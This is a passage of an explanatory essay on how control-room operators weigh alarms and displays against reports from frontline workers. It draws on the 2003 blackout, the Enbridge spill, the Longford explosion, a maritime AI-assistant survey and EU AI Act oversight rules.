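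An operator told FirstEnergy's computer staff only at 3:42 p.m. that nothing seemed to be updating. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC, the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability standards, more than 90 minutes passed before operators suspected the alarm system. At 4:06 p.m. the company lost the line whose failure set off the uncontrollable cascade.

The operators clearly over-trusted the alarm system when they treated its silence as evidence against a fault. Silence from a dead alarm system has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not weaken the evidence from a phone call. In the invented example, the chance of a fault is 0.3% if the silence counts as evidence and 5.7% if it doesn't. The operators couldn't have known the alarms were dead when AEP first called, but the call was a reason to find out. Checking the breakers on another screen would have taken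 little effort, although the screens were refreshing very slowly for part of the afternoon.

The dispute was only partly between a screen and the field. The Perry operator was at the site, and an AEP technician at a substation confirmed that the first line had disconnected, but AEP's dispatchers and the regional grid coordinators who phoned were looking at their own displays. AEP also doubted its own evidence and decided at 3:20 p.m. to treat the substation's records as a "fluke".

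Frontline workers made mistakes too. A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree and reported it at 3:45 p.m., but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on the line they named, which added to the confusion. The sensible response to such a report is to check the neighbouring lines, because people can easily misname something they saw correctly.

Several of the failures that day had little to do with over-trust:

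- FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when two servers failed, but did not tell the control room.
- Operators kept separate handwritten logs, and one worked across the hall from the others, so they rarely shared what callers had told them.
- The company did not work out what the grid could still withstand after a power plant shut down at 1:31 p.m.
- It had let trees grow into the space beneath its lines. The three lines failed while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings.

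The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), also had only a partial view of the grid. An analyst there had turned off the automatic trigger on a monitoring program to fix a problem and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

It is uncertain how much difference calibrated trust would have made. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that by around 3:46 p.m., the only way to avert the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. If the operators had believed AEP at 2:32 p.m., they would have had more than an hour's warning. But the line was working again by then, and the staff had no simulator training in emergencies, so they might not have known how to respond to the warning.

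### Michigan, 2010: true alarms and a wrong explanation

At Enbridge, the display was largely right, but the controllers explained away what it showed. One of the company's oil pipelines ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture. During that time, its staff restarted the line twice, which accounted for 81% of the estimated 843,444 gallons that escaped.

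The pipeline ruptured during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Pressure alarms appeared within seconds, followed by an alarm from the leak-detection software, which compares the oil going into the line with the oil coming out. An analyst who specialised in this software attributed the alarm to column separation, in which a vapour bubble leaves the pipe only partly full. The alarm then cleared, as these alarms do when the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying.

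Column separation and a rupture look similar on the screen, so the alarm was little help in choosing between them. The controllers needed evidence that fitted one explanation better than the other, and there was plenty. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, whereas column separation usually occurs where the elevation changes. If the column had separated, pumping more oil into the line should also have closed the gap.

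The first restart began at 4:04 a.m. A shift lead estimated that the gap would close in about 20 minutes, but almost an hour later the pressure beyond Marshall had barely changed. The operator was pumping in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking."

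That remark makes it hard to describe him as over-trusting. After the second restart he said it looked like a leak and that something felt wrong. An operator at the receiving terminal also told the analyst and the shift leads that he was worried about a leak. NTSB investigators found that the controllers had the authority to stop the flow, but in practice the analyst had become the team's leader, and even the on-call supervisor deferred to him. The operator who made the remark still relied on the analyst's explanation, although his trust had fallen.

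The over-trust at Enbridge was mostly in things other than the display. Staff gave too much weight to the analyst's theory and too little to indications such as zero pressure. Managers trusted a rule that required a line to be shut down if operators couldn't resolve the alarms within ten minutes. But staff had grown used to exceeding that limit, and during the first restart they followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed it.

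The company also relied on the public to report a spill. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager did not think so, saying, "We haven't had any phone calls." Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, more than six hours before the first restart. Firefighters searched for a gas leak and found none. The 911 dispatchers did not contact Enbridge and told later callers that the fire department had already investigated.

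The absence of calls would have been good evidence against a leak only if a leak was very likely to prompt a call that reached Edmonton. Suppose the manager had thought a leak and column separation equally likely. If 90% of leaks led to a call by then, hearing nothing would cut the chance of a leak to about 9%. If half did, the chance would be about a third. With a river system nearby, either chance of a leak was a good reason to send someone.

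His refusal came after both restarts, so sending someone then would have saved an hour at most. Sending someone at 5:03 a.m., when the staff first shut the line down, would have mattered much more. There is no evidence that anyone in the control centre asked a person near Marshall to look. A gas utility worker reported the leak at 11:17 a.m., and Enbridge began closing valves within minutes.

As in Ohio, some of the causes had nothing to do with trust. A 2005 inspection detected the crack that later ruptured, but Enbridge did not dig up the pipe there. The company had also trained its operators individually, not in teams with the analysts and shift leads. Trusting the alarms more would have made the spill much smaller, but it wouldn't have prevented the rupture.

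### False alarms and alarm floods

Enbridge's controllers had learned from experience to doubt leak alarms. The alarms went off fairly often when lines were starting up or shutting down, and analysts usually blamed column separation or faulty pressure sensors. Few staff had ever dealt with a rupture.

Suppose that a leak alarm sounds in 95% of startups with a leak and in 1% of startups without one, and that one startup in 10,000 has a leak. The controllers will then get about 105 false alarms for every real one, so someone who dismisses them all will be right 99% of the time. But if a missed leak costs 1,000 times as much as a check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.1%. After an alarm, that chance is about 0.9%, so each alarm is worth checking even though most are false.

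Distrust can also be too general. According to the NTSB, records showed that leak alarms were rare on the pipeline that ruptured. The controllers' experience of false alarms during startups and shutdowns in general seems to have made them less likely to believe an alarm on a line that seldom produced one. In Lee and See's terms, their distrust lacked functional specificity. A screen that listed each line's alarm history beside a new alarm might have helped, although the controllers could have looked up that history and did not.

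They had one good reason to doubt the software. Workers had closed valves at a pumping station for an inspection, but the software's settings did not reflect this during the first restart, which produced extra signs of column separation. But the reading of almost no pressure at Marshall did not depend on those settings.

Raising the alarm threshold is the simplest way to cut false alarms, but it also causes the system to miss more real faults. The NTSB instead recommended that Enbridge make its leak detection accurate during startups, shutdowns and column separation. This addresses the cause of the distrust, because if a system is accurate only when the flow is steady, controllers will stop trusting it in the conditions where they most need it.

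In an alarm flood, so many alarms arrive at once that people can't deal with them, even if every alarm is true. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) observes that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to notice, understand and act correctly. If 100 alarms arrive in that time, a controller has six seconds for each.

The 2005 Texas City explosion, which Johnsen and Park cite as an accident caused by a high number of alarms and a heavy workload, isn't a very good example of an alarm flood, because two of the most important alarms there stayed silent. The Midwest ISO, FirstEnergy's coordinator, is a closer example from the 2003 blackout. Its operators missed the alarms they received when FirstEnergy's circuit breakers opened. Each alarm named a breaker, and an operator had to look up which line it belonged to. A tool for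 predicting overloads also showed several hundred possible violations at around 3 p.m. Neither the Midwest ISO, which had more alarms than it could interpret that afternoon, nor FirstEnergy, which had too few, recognised that the first line had failed.

More advice may not solve the problem. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, the AI system that had helped in easier scenarios made little difference when alarms flooded the screen.

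### Showing how sure the system is

Before the second restart at Enbridge, a shift lead asked the analyst whether the leak alarm was valid or invalid. The analyst said it was false because the software was unreliable when there was column separation. But if the software can't distinguish a leak from column separation, its alarm is weak evidence of a leak and no evidence that the pipe is sound, so the accurate answer was "we can't tell".

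A display that showed the system's confidence could make this answer visible. It would need to show confidence for the current situation, because an average can hide the failures that matter. A pipeline display might mark its leak estimate as 95% reliable in steady flow and "unable to determine" during a startup. However, software can lower its confidence only for problems it can detect, so such a display at Texas City would probably have shown high confidence in a false level reading.

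There is little direct evidence. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) recommends that AI systems make their uncertainties understandable to operators, but the study did not test a display that does so. Its survey is mainly useful for its findings about trust.

In one survey, maritime professionals and students viewed still images of two possible ship collisions. One situation was clear and the other had dense traffic. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Participants first decided what to do on their own, then saw advice from a simulated AI assistant, with scores showing how much the ships' speed and rudder had influenced that advice.

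Participants trusted the assistant cautiously. They mostly disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on positive statements about it. Trust was nearly identical in the clear and the ambiguous situations, and did not differ significantly by age or experience at sea. Few said they had changed their decision after seeing the advice.

This could look like healthy scepticism or distrust, but the survey can't distinguish either from simple agreement. The assistant was always right, and most participants had already reached the expected decision, so they had little reason to change it. With an assistant that was never wrong, the survey also can't show whether their trust was calibrated. Testing that would require an assistant that is sometimes wrong, ideally more often in dense traffic, to see whether trust falls as accuracy does.

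In their comments, some participants worried about faulty sensors and jammed GPS signals, and others worried that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves. Jirak and colleagues acknowledge that the static images may have been too unrealistic. Sailors' responses to an imaginary assistant on a web page may be a poor guide to how they would use a real one on a night watch.

### What Article 14 requires

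Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

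These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence*. The regulation that postponed them came into force on July 27, 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

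Even then, the article will cover only part of the problem, because it applies to AI systems and would probably exclude the ordinary gauges and fixed-rule alarms in most of the accidents described so far. Johnsen and Park prefer the broader goal of "meaningful human control", which also covers staffing, training and how the organisation divides responsibility. Enbridge's analyst and controllers could override their software, and they used that ability to dismiss a correct alarm.

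Knowing about automation bias may not help much either. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, telling people that a program could make mistakes worked less well than letting them see it fail. A provider could help a control room more by stating how often its system looks normal during each kind of fault, because that rate determines how much weight a normal screen should carry when someone phones to report a fault. For rare faults, the provider may have too few cases to know the rate.

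## What frontline workers know that the screen does not

How much weight a worried phone call deserves depends on the caller. A new recruit is likely to be wrong more often than someone who has worked on the same pump for ten years, and even the experienced worker may judge some faults better than others.

Frontline expertise is the skill and knowledge that people gain by working at the site, some of which is hard to put into words or data. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of a particular field that comes from experience or training and leads to superior, reproducible performance. They include reproducibility because a single success could be luck.

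Seniority is therefore a poor measure of expertise. People usually need thousands of hours of practice to become expert, but their performance levels off if the work stops challenging them, so twenty years of easy shifts may teach little more than five. Formal qualifications are not much better. British paper-makers needed none to enter the trade, yet took seven to ten years to train their senses. Working close to the equipment is not enough either, since even a contractor on their first day does that. Confidence can also mislead. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

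Where performance isn't measured, researchers often rely on colleagues' opinions to judge who is skilled. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give the example of firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread so far under a different captain. A controller could ask a field crew to compare their colleagues in a similar way, though reputations can be wrong.

### What there is to know

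Perception is the most obvious part of frontline expertise. For *Memories of a Dying Industry*, Krebs (2017) observed and interviewed paper-makers at Frogmore Mill in southern England, who still run a machine built in 1902. They touch the moving sheet to judge how damp it is, and listen to the vacuum that sucks water out of the pulp because it gets louder when the pulp is wetter. One of them, Jim Patterson, used to read a book on night shifts while he felt the reel for thin spots and corrected them without looking up. Laboratory tests were slower, and the mill could have made 10 to 15 tons of waste before a result came back.

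A worker also needs to remember how a particular machine normally behaves. A former manager at Frogmore, who was notoriously deaf, once walked into the machine house and told Patterson that one of about 200 bearings had failed. An inspection proved him right. Patterson thinks the manager felt the vibration, but he must also have known how that machine usually shook and where its bearings were.

Frontline workers also know about informal repairs and workarounds. Operators at CAPECO, for example, habitually ignored a computer they knew to be unreliable. This knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who need it, and part of the problem with the level transmitter at Texas City was that it didn't reach them.

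People at a site tend to know who is doing what. The workers who had closed valves at Enbridge's pumping station, for example, could have told the analyst which ones were shut.

Workers can record a closed valve or a temporary repair in a log, but the ability to judge damp paper by feel is much harder to pass on.

### From the mill floor to the screen

The classic account of moving this kind of work to a screen is Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Zuboff, a social psychologist, spent several years studying workplaces as they adopted computers. The workplaces included three paper mills, a bank and a pharmaceutical company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*.

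Pulp operators used to judge the process partly by touch and smell. At the Piney Wood mill, they now worked from screens in a control room. Many felt that their work had become "invisible and intangible", and they mistrusted the data. One operator said the biggest problem was knowing what a number meant.

Zuboff distinguished two kinds of skill. Action-centred skill depends on the body and on being present at the equipment. People learn it by watching, copying and doing, and seldom put it into words. Intellective skill is the ability to work with symbols, using abstraction, explicit inference and step-by-step reasoning. For example, a paper-maker can tell at once by touch that a sheet is damp, but a controller who sees the moisture reading rise has to work out whether the pulp, the steam or the sensor has changed.

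Zuboff also saw gains in the change. The computers recorded information about the process that had not been available before, and distance from the machine gave people a chance to reflect. She expected operators to become so practised at reading the data that this skill, too, would become partly unspoken. If so, a controller and a field worker who disagree may both be experts who know different things.

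Her research describes how workers experienced the change, but it doesn't measure how many faults they caught before and after. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones examined 186 articles that cited the book in leading information-systems journals up to 2011. Only 33 used its ideas in any detail, and he found it remarkable that nobody had tested such a widely cited theory.

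Two stories from the Frogmore paper-makers suggest that hands-on knowledge and skill with instruments can complement each other. In 1985 Steve Fuller left Britain to help start up a large, highly instrumented newsprint machine in South Africa. He had watched engineers build it, knew where nearly every pump and motor was, and experienced the instruments as an extension of his senses. Patterson told Krebs about another crew, who had trained only on a computer. One night their screen showed a thin spot forming in the paper. They followed the manual and stayed in the control room until an experienced paper-maker arrived on the day shift, recognised a ridge in the machine's wire and replaced the wire.

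The second story is Patterson's own account, and he may have judged the crew harshly because he did not regard them as real paper-makers. If his account is accurate, the display correctly showed the thin spot, but the crew lacked the experience to recognise its cause.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. His usual example was a face, which people can pick out from a crowd without being able to say how. As Christiansen (2025) explains in *Human Expertise as Technology*, Polanyi thought people could not reduce all knowledge to rules and would always lose something when they tried to pass tacit knowledge on. He saw tacit knowledge as a dimension of knowledge in general, so even a controller reading a chart relies on some of it.

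Larrick and Feiler offer a more mundane explanation. Learners begin by telling themselves what to do, one step at a time. With practice the steps become automatic, and people lose track of them. An expert may therefore be a poor teacher and give an incomplete or even wrong account of their own method.

A caller who tells the controller "it just sounds wrong" may be an expert who has noticed a real cue or someone with a baseless hunch. Either may be unable to explain why, so the lack of an explanation does little to help the controller tell them apart.

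Careful interviewing can sometimes reveal how workers know what they know. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the babies' blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it, but researchers identified a range of cues by taking them through specific cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, and its researchers turned the findings into a training course.

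The nurses' case is unusually good evidence for frontline expertise because a blood test independently checked their judgements. It also shows that tacit knowledge can be put into words, though the new nurses still had to learn to see the cues on real babies.

### Chief engineers and silent alarms

Christiansen used a similar method, called cognitive task analysis, to find out what experienced ship's engineers notice that a monitoring system misses. He asked a focus group of three Norwegian chief engineers to imagine entering a familiar engine room and realising that something was wrong, although no alarm had gone off. All three engineers had more than ten years' experience at sea and now taught marine engineering.

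They described faults that they or their crews had detected in several ways:

- **Sound:** a bad gearbox bearing, a missing tooth on a thruster gear, a faulty air compressor and a faulty engine inlet valve.
- **Heat:** an overloaded thruster with a worn bearing, which one of them noticed as he approached the compartment.
- **Vibration:** a speed regulator that had stuck at full throttle as the ship approached port. The chief felt that something was wrong and phoned the bridge seconds before the mate there realised.
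- **Force:** a ventilation fault that changed the air pressure, and so the effort needed to open the engine-room door. One possible cause was a fan wired to run backwards.
- **Smell:** small leaks of coolant and fuel. The monitoring system would detect lost coolant only once the engine overheated, and it almost never detected fuel leaks.

Vision hardly featured, because the chiefs thought that even a beginner could spot a pool of oil on the floor.

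Hearing a fault did not guarantee a good decision. The crews acted on three of the four sounds and greatly reduced the damage. In the fourth case, the chief engineer decided to leave the inlet valve alone, and the engine broke down completely.

Christiansen summarised the engineers' views on sound in a formula:

V = Q × ΔS/Δt

V is the value of the detection function, roughly how well a person can detect the fault. Q is their relative experience, and ΔS/Δt is how quickly the sound changes. S is the strength of the sound at each frequency. It also depends on the ship's speed and trim, so an engineer has to compare sounds heard at similar speed and trim.

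The formula is an untested suggestion based on three people's recollections, but it has a plausible implication. If a bearing's sound changes by the same amount over 180 days instead of one, V is 180 times smaller, and someone who hears the bearing every day may never notice the change. A recorder could compare today's sound with one from six months ago, when the bearing was running at the same speed.

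The chiefs seemed aware of this sort of problem. They thought an expert needed time aboard a ship to learn what was normal, but should move to another within three years to avoid becoming too comfortable. By that reasoning, the best listener would be neither a newcomer nor the person who had been there longest.

The study shows that experienced engineers sometimes beat the monitoring system, but not how often. People remember a noise that turned out to be a broken gear better than dozens of harmless ones. Without a count of misses and false alarms, a controller can't judge how much weight to give an engineer's report. Christiansen acknowledges that the study needs more varied groups, and that engineers who went on to teach may be more methodical than most.

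### What gives a train driver authority

*'The eyes and ears of the railway'* (Chung and Fisher, 2025), a larger study of British train drivers, looked at how they use what they know when a central room disagrees with them. It drew on 46 interviews with drivers, managers and directors at several train companies. One of the researchers also observed driver training and tried a simulator.

Train drivers learn each route under supervision and learn how each type of train handles. With repetition, much of this knowledge becomes physical. One driver said he would know where he was with his eyes shut, because he had felt the same pieces of track so many times. A driver who feels an unfamiliar bump knows that something has changed, and drivers' reports of such bumps often lead to official warnings for others. In autumn, drivers expect slippery leaves on the rails, brake more cautiously and listen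 for the clunking of a locked wheel.

Chung and Fisher argue that this contact with the track gives drivers "epistemic authority", meaning others trust them as a source of knowledge. But in several of the disputes they describe, bodily skill played little part. When a train's doors opened on the wrong side in London, the company's control room told the driver that the problem was sorted and he could go. He phoned the Network Rail signaller, who agreed that he should not go. Another driver said that when he quoted the rule book at his company's controllers, they backed down nine times out of ten.

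The drivers often won by knowing the rules and whom to call. In the London case, the driver used one central room to check another rather than simply overruling the centre. The company could be fined for delays, so it had a financial reason to keep the train moving that the signaller did not have.

Drivers also have secure jobs and a strong union, to which about 96% of them belong. Chung and Fisher acknowledge that this probably helps drivers refuse an instruction. A short-term contractor might feel the same bump and not report it.

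The evidence is mainly people's own accounts, and the controllers on the other end of the phone might remember these disputes differently. The researchers also link drivers' judgement to the railway's excellent safety record. This is plausible, but interviews can't separate the effect of drivers' judgement from the effects of the interlocking and other safeguards.

### When a hunch deserves belief

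Kahneman and Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, usually by thinking of a single workable option. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he understood each candidate, but results from the training school showed his predictions were almost worthless.

They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose plenty of hands. A person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they are right.

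A thin spot in the paper meets both conditions. The paper-maker feels it, adjusts the air and feels the reel again. If he does this five times a shift for 200 shifts a year, he makes 1,000 attempts a year and soon finds out whether each one worked.

A disaster seen once in a career does not meet the second condition. Suppose a certain kind of rupture happens at a site once every 50 years on average. Someone who works there for 30 years has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one and about a 12% chance of seeing two or more. Most veterans will have had no practice with such a rupture, so their long service adds little to their judgement of it.

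But a worker who learns from daily experience what is normal can notice a departure from it that they have never seen before. The chief engineer did not need long experience of stuck regulators to feel that his ship was going too fast. Lecture slides from UC Irvine on Kahneman and Klein's paper make the related point, under the heading "fractionated expertise", that professionals meet tasks they have had no opportunity to master, and that some try to use their knowledge for purposes it doesn't suit.

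This suggests that a controller should weigh each claim in a phone call separately. "Something has changed" deserves a lot of weight from someone who knows the equipment well. "It's the bearing" deserves as much only if the caller has seen bearings fail and learned the cause. "It's safe to carry on" needs the most evidence when a mistake would be catastrophic, because the caller may have heard the same noise a hundred times without harm and still know little about the occasion when it is dangerous.

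Feedback can also be missing for everyday decisions. A driver who refuses to move a train rarely finds out whether moving it would have caused an accident. One driver told Chung and Fisher that he stayed at a platform late at night because staff said a distressed woman was threatening to jump in front of the train. His company's control room rang every ten minutes to ask whether he could move, and he got home at three in the morning. He was surely right to wait, whether or not he was good at predicting what she would do, because a delay is so much less serious than a death.

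Companies can improve the feedback in other cases. If a driver reports an odd bump, telling the driver whether the track crew found a cracked rail would make the next report more informative.

### What people at the site get wrong

People who live with a danger can stop seeing it as one. Krebs found that former paper-makers treated accidents in which someone lost a fingertip as a kind of rite of passage. This weakens the case for deferring to local workers on which risks are acceptable, even where they are excellent at running the machine. An outsider may be better at recognising that such injuries are unacceptable.

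Local workers also see only part of the network. A driver can feel a fault in the track but can't tell from the cab how many trains are waiting behind, or whether other drivers have reported bumps nearby. In Ohio, the tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but named the wrong line. It makes sense to let each side judge what it can observe, but this is harder when the controller has already reached a conclusion.

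Frontline workers keep some of what they know to themselves or among their peers. Crews at paper mills sometimes kept their methods secret because shifts competed for production bonuses. Train drivers share near misses with one another, but one admitted that drivers were less keen to share their mistakes with management. A company may therefore underestimate what its workers know, partly because it has given them reasons not to share it.

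### What sensors have captured

Some of what workers once sensed is now ordinary data. A large modern machine would have a vibration monitor on the bearing that the deaf manager noticed. A column in the trade publication Nip Impressions describes neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, predicting the moisture of paper and its ash content, which operators once judged by taste. Older paper-makers resisted instruments at first, when they were unreliable, but accepted them once they made the job easier.

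| What workers know or notice | How far sensors or records have captured it |
|---|---|
| Bearing vibration in a paper mill | Largely, through monitors on large modern machines |
| Moisture and ash content of paper | Largely, through measurement and prediction |
| Early signs of infection in newborn babies | Partly, in a course that teaches nurses what to look for |
| A change in an engine's sound | Possible in principle, but Christiansen's method is untested |
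| A small fuel leak | Almost never by the systems on the chief engineers' ships |
| A temporary repair or a closed valve | Only if somebody records it |
| A general feeling that something is wrong | Not captured, because the engineers could not break it down |

Software that learns from examples avoids part of Polanyi's problem. It can now recognise faces, although nobody has written down the rules people use to do so. To detect faults, it needs recordings of the right signal and a record of what turned out to be wrong. People develop reliable intuition under similar conditions, so the everyday faults on which an experienced worker deserves most trust are often the easiest to detect automatically. Both the worker and the software have little to learn from when a fault happens once in 50 years.

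Machines are also more consistent than people. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test. A statistical model of how each clinician used the scores almost always did better than that clinician, apparently because people apply their own rules inconsistently. A vibration monitor likewise applies the same threshold day and night.

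However, recording every cue may not capture workers' skill in using them. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of everything visible in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, although it was accurate, apparently because it disrupted how they usually picked out what mattered. A field operator who moves to a screen full of accurate readings might have the same trouble, at least at first.

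Sensors are also fixed in place, whereas a chief engineer who hears an odd noise can walk towards it, put a hand on the casing and ask a colleague to listen. Christiansen found that this kind of curiosity drove the engineers' fault-finding, much of which had no written procedure.

Even careful research can miss some of what frontline workers know. Christiansen quotes David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, warning about studies like his own. Woods says system designers often want to reduce an operator's contribution to a few rules and automate them. If the study is shallow, the rules will look complete, and the company will find it easier to dismiss the operator's importance.

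## How frontline expertise loses its place

A company can lose frontline expertise without anyone deciding to get rid of it. The company moves a control room, leaves a vacancy unfilled or installs a better gauge, each for a sensible reason. Ten years later, nobody at the site has some of the skills that workers there once had.

This displacement has four forms, each of which can happen without the others and has its own signs.

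| What the site loses | A sign that it has happened | What else could explain the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: decisions move to the centre | Field crews have to ask permission for things they used to do themselves, such as stopping a pump | The decision may affect other sites that the crew can't see |
| Presence: the company moves experts away or cuts their jobs | Someone who understands the equipment takes longer to reach it | The equipment may need experts less often |
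| Practice: skills decay because nobody uses them | People are slower or make more mistakes when they do a task by hand | The task may have become harder, or the crew may be newer |
| Credibility: spoken reports count for less than recorded data | Controllers check fewer of the problems that field workers phone in | Callers may be raising more false alarms |

All four signs are comparisons over time, so a company that wants to detect displacement has to start counting before it installs the new display.

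### The argument step by step

The argument that central displays cause displacement goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions go to wherever the information appears to be.
2. A central display makes the centre look well informed.
3. Staff and training follow the decisions.
4. Skills that people don't practise decay.
5. So when the display fails, the expertise needed to cope is missing.

A company may displace frontline staff faster when its display is good, because it has more reason to rely on the display and fewer failures to remind it of what the staff used to know. This implies that expertise will be missing during a failure, but it does not establish how often failures happen or how much the expertise would have helped.

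### Who gets to decide

Enbridge's controllers deferred to the analyst who could interpret the leak-detection software, which is some evidence that decisions shift to whoever appears to have the information. But the analyst was in the control centre too, so the case doesn't show how influence moves from a site to a centre.

British train drivers are a counterexample, because they often win disputes with control rooms that have far more information about the network. Where formal rules protect a worker's authority to decide, as they do for these drivers, that authority doesn't seem to shift to whoever has the most information.

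Companies also move decisions from frontline staff to control centres for reasons unrelated to information, such as the staff savings behind Network Rail's signalling plan. If cost is the main reason, making the gaps in displays clearer will do little to prevent the displacement of frontline expertise, because the company would have centralised anyway.

### Longford: the engineers move to Melbourne

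The clearest example of a display making a distant office look informed comes from Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, where an explosion on September 25, 1998, killed two workers and injured eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the explosion affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses.

The accident began when pumps that circulated warm oil stopped and operators could not restart them. Without the oil, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, which made its steel brittle. Nearly four hours later, workers restarted a pump. Hot oil entered the cold exchanger, which cracked and released a cloud of flammable vapour.

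According to Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire*, Esso moved its plant engineers to Melbourne in 1992. Melbourne is about two hours' drive from the plant. Part of the engineers' job had been to check that the plant was running within safe limits.

Esso's production manager told the royal commission that the move had nothing to do with the accident, because a data system gave engineers the plant's current and past readings. The coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, make this hard to accept. The computerised control system that supplied those readings recorded only about 30% of the instruments in the part of the plant that exploded. Esso also set up a surveillance group after the move, but it typically worked on specific engineering projects and did not monitor the plant's ongoing condition.

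That left the monitoring to operators and supervisors, who concentrated on immediate production. For days before the explosion, they ran a tower with too much cold liquid in the bottom. The alarms for this were so frequent that operators treated them as a nuisance. The royal commission thought qualified engineers who regularly reviewed the readings would very likely have spotted the warning signs.

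Ronald Rawson, the area operator that day, told the World Socialist Web Site (1999) that when the engineers were still on site, an operator with a problem could call one, who would come and walk around the plant with him. On the morning of the explosion, the most senior person at the plant phoned the plant manager about an oil leak. The plant manager told him to ring the production manager in Melbourne, who was out, so the caller had to leave a message.

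### What the royal commission concluded

The royal commission criticised Esso for making the move without the risk assessment its own rules required. It also found that the move deprived operators of the engineers' knowledge and engineers of close knowledge of the plant. The engineers still visited often and took phone calls, but the commission did not think this replaced the informal conversations through which the two groups had learned from each other.

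The commission did not conclude that the move caused the explosion. Its main finding was that Esso had failed to give its employees the knowledge to deal with what happened. Neither the operators nor their supervisors understood how dangerous it was to lose the warm oil, and they had no current procedure for it. Esso had budgeted for a systematic hazard study of that part of the plant in four successive years but never carried it out. The commission was sure that the study would have revealed the danger.

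The commission was also cautious about Esso's motives. It said that, to the extent that the missing study and the engineers' transfer came from a wish to control costs, Esso's policies "may have been a contributing factor", but it could not establish a more direct link. The World Socialist Web Site, a left-wing outlet that thought the commission too lenient, quotes the passage.

The coroner later went further and found "little doubt" that the lack of on-site engineering support contributed to the disaster. But the coroner relied mainly on evidence from the royal commission and Esso's criminal trial, so this firmer conclusion is not independent confirmation. A case note for insurers by the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) also links the change to centralised engineering support with poor plant performance that nobody challenged.

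Engineers at the site could plausibly have made a difference. A month earlier, the plant had lost its flow of warm oil in a similar way, without serious consequences, and nobody filed a report. An engineer who worked there every day might have heard about it anyway. But on-site engineers might also have missed the danger, and a hazard study might have exposed it wherever the engineers worked.

Longford fits the displacement argument less well than it first appears. As the engineers left, Esso gave operators more responsibility for running the plant and solving its problems, without training to match. Operators therefore had more authority but less expert support. The lesson is more about giving people the knowledge to make their decisions than about keeping decisions away from the centre.

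Some relevant knowledge remained at the plant. A maintenance fitter saw the ice-cold equipment, recognised the danger and cycled away with his workmates just before the explosion. He had learned about it in the Navy, not from Esso. One such person on site was not enough to protect the others.

### Norwegian platforms with partners on shore

Experts on shore can help workers at a site without weakening their role. From the mid-2000s, Norwegian oil companies used live data and video to connect offshore platforms to support centres on land, an approach they called integrated operations. Kari Skarholt and colleagues studied this approach at Statoil's Kristin platform in the Norwegian Sea, where managers on the platform and on shore worked as one team and met regularly by video. The small offshore crew kept considerable freedom in how it did its work. The researchers thought both sides benefited,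 because people on shore understood the platform's problems better and the crew could get specialist help more easily.

Platform staff at Kristin kept their expertise partly because of how the company organised the work. A video link let them explain to the centre what they were seeing, whereas Esso's data system at Longford carried only readings. The Kristin case suggests that a centre can gain information and influence while the site keeps its expertise.

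The evidence is descriptive, though, and one of the researchers worked for Statoil. Kristin was also a new platform that had a small crew from the start, so there was no earlier period to compare it with. The study can show that the arrangement worked reasonably well for the people involved, but not whether a larger crew would have known more.

### Skills that nobody uses

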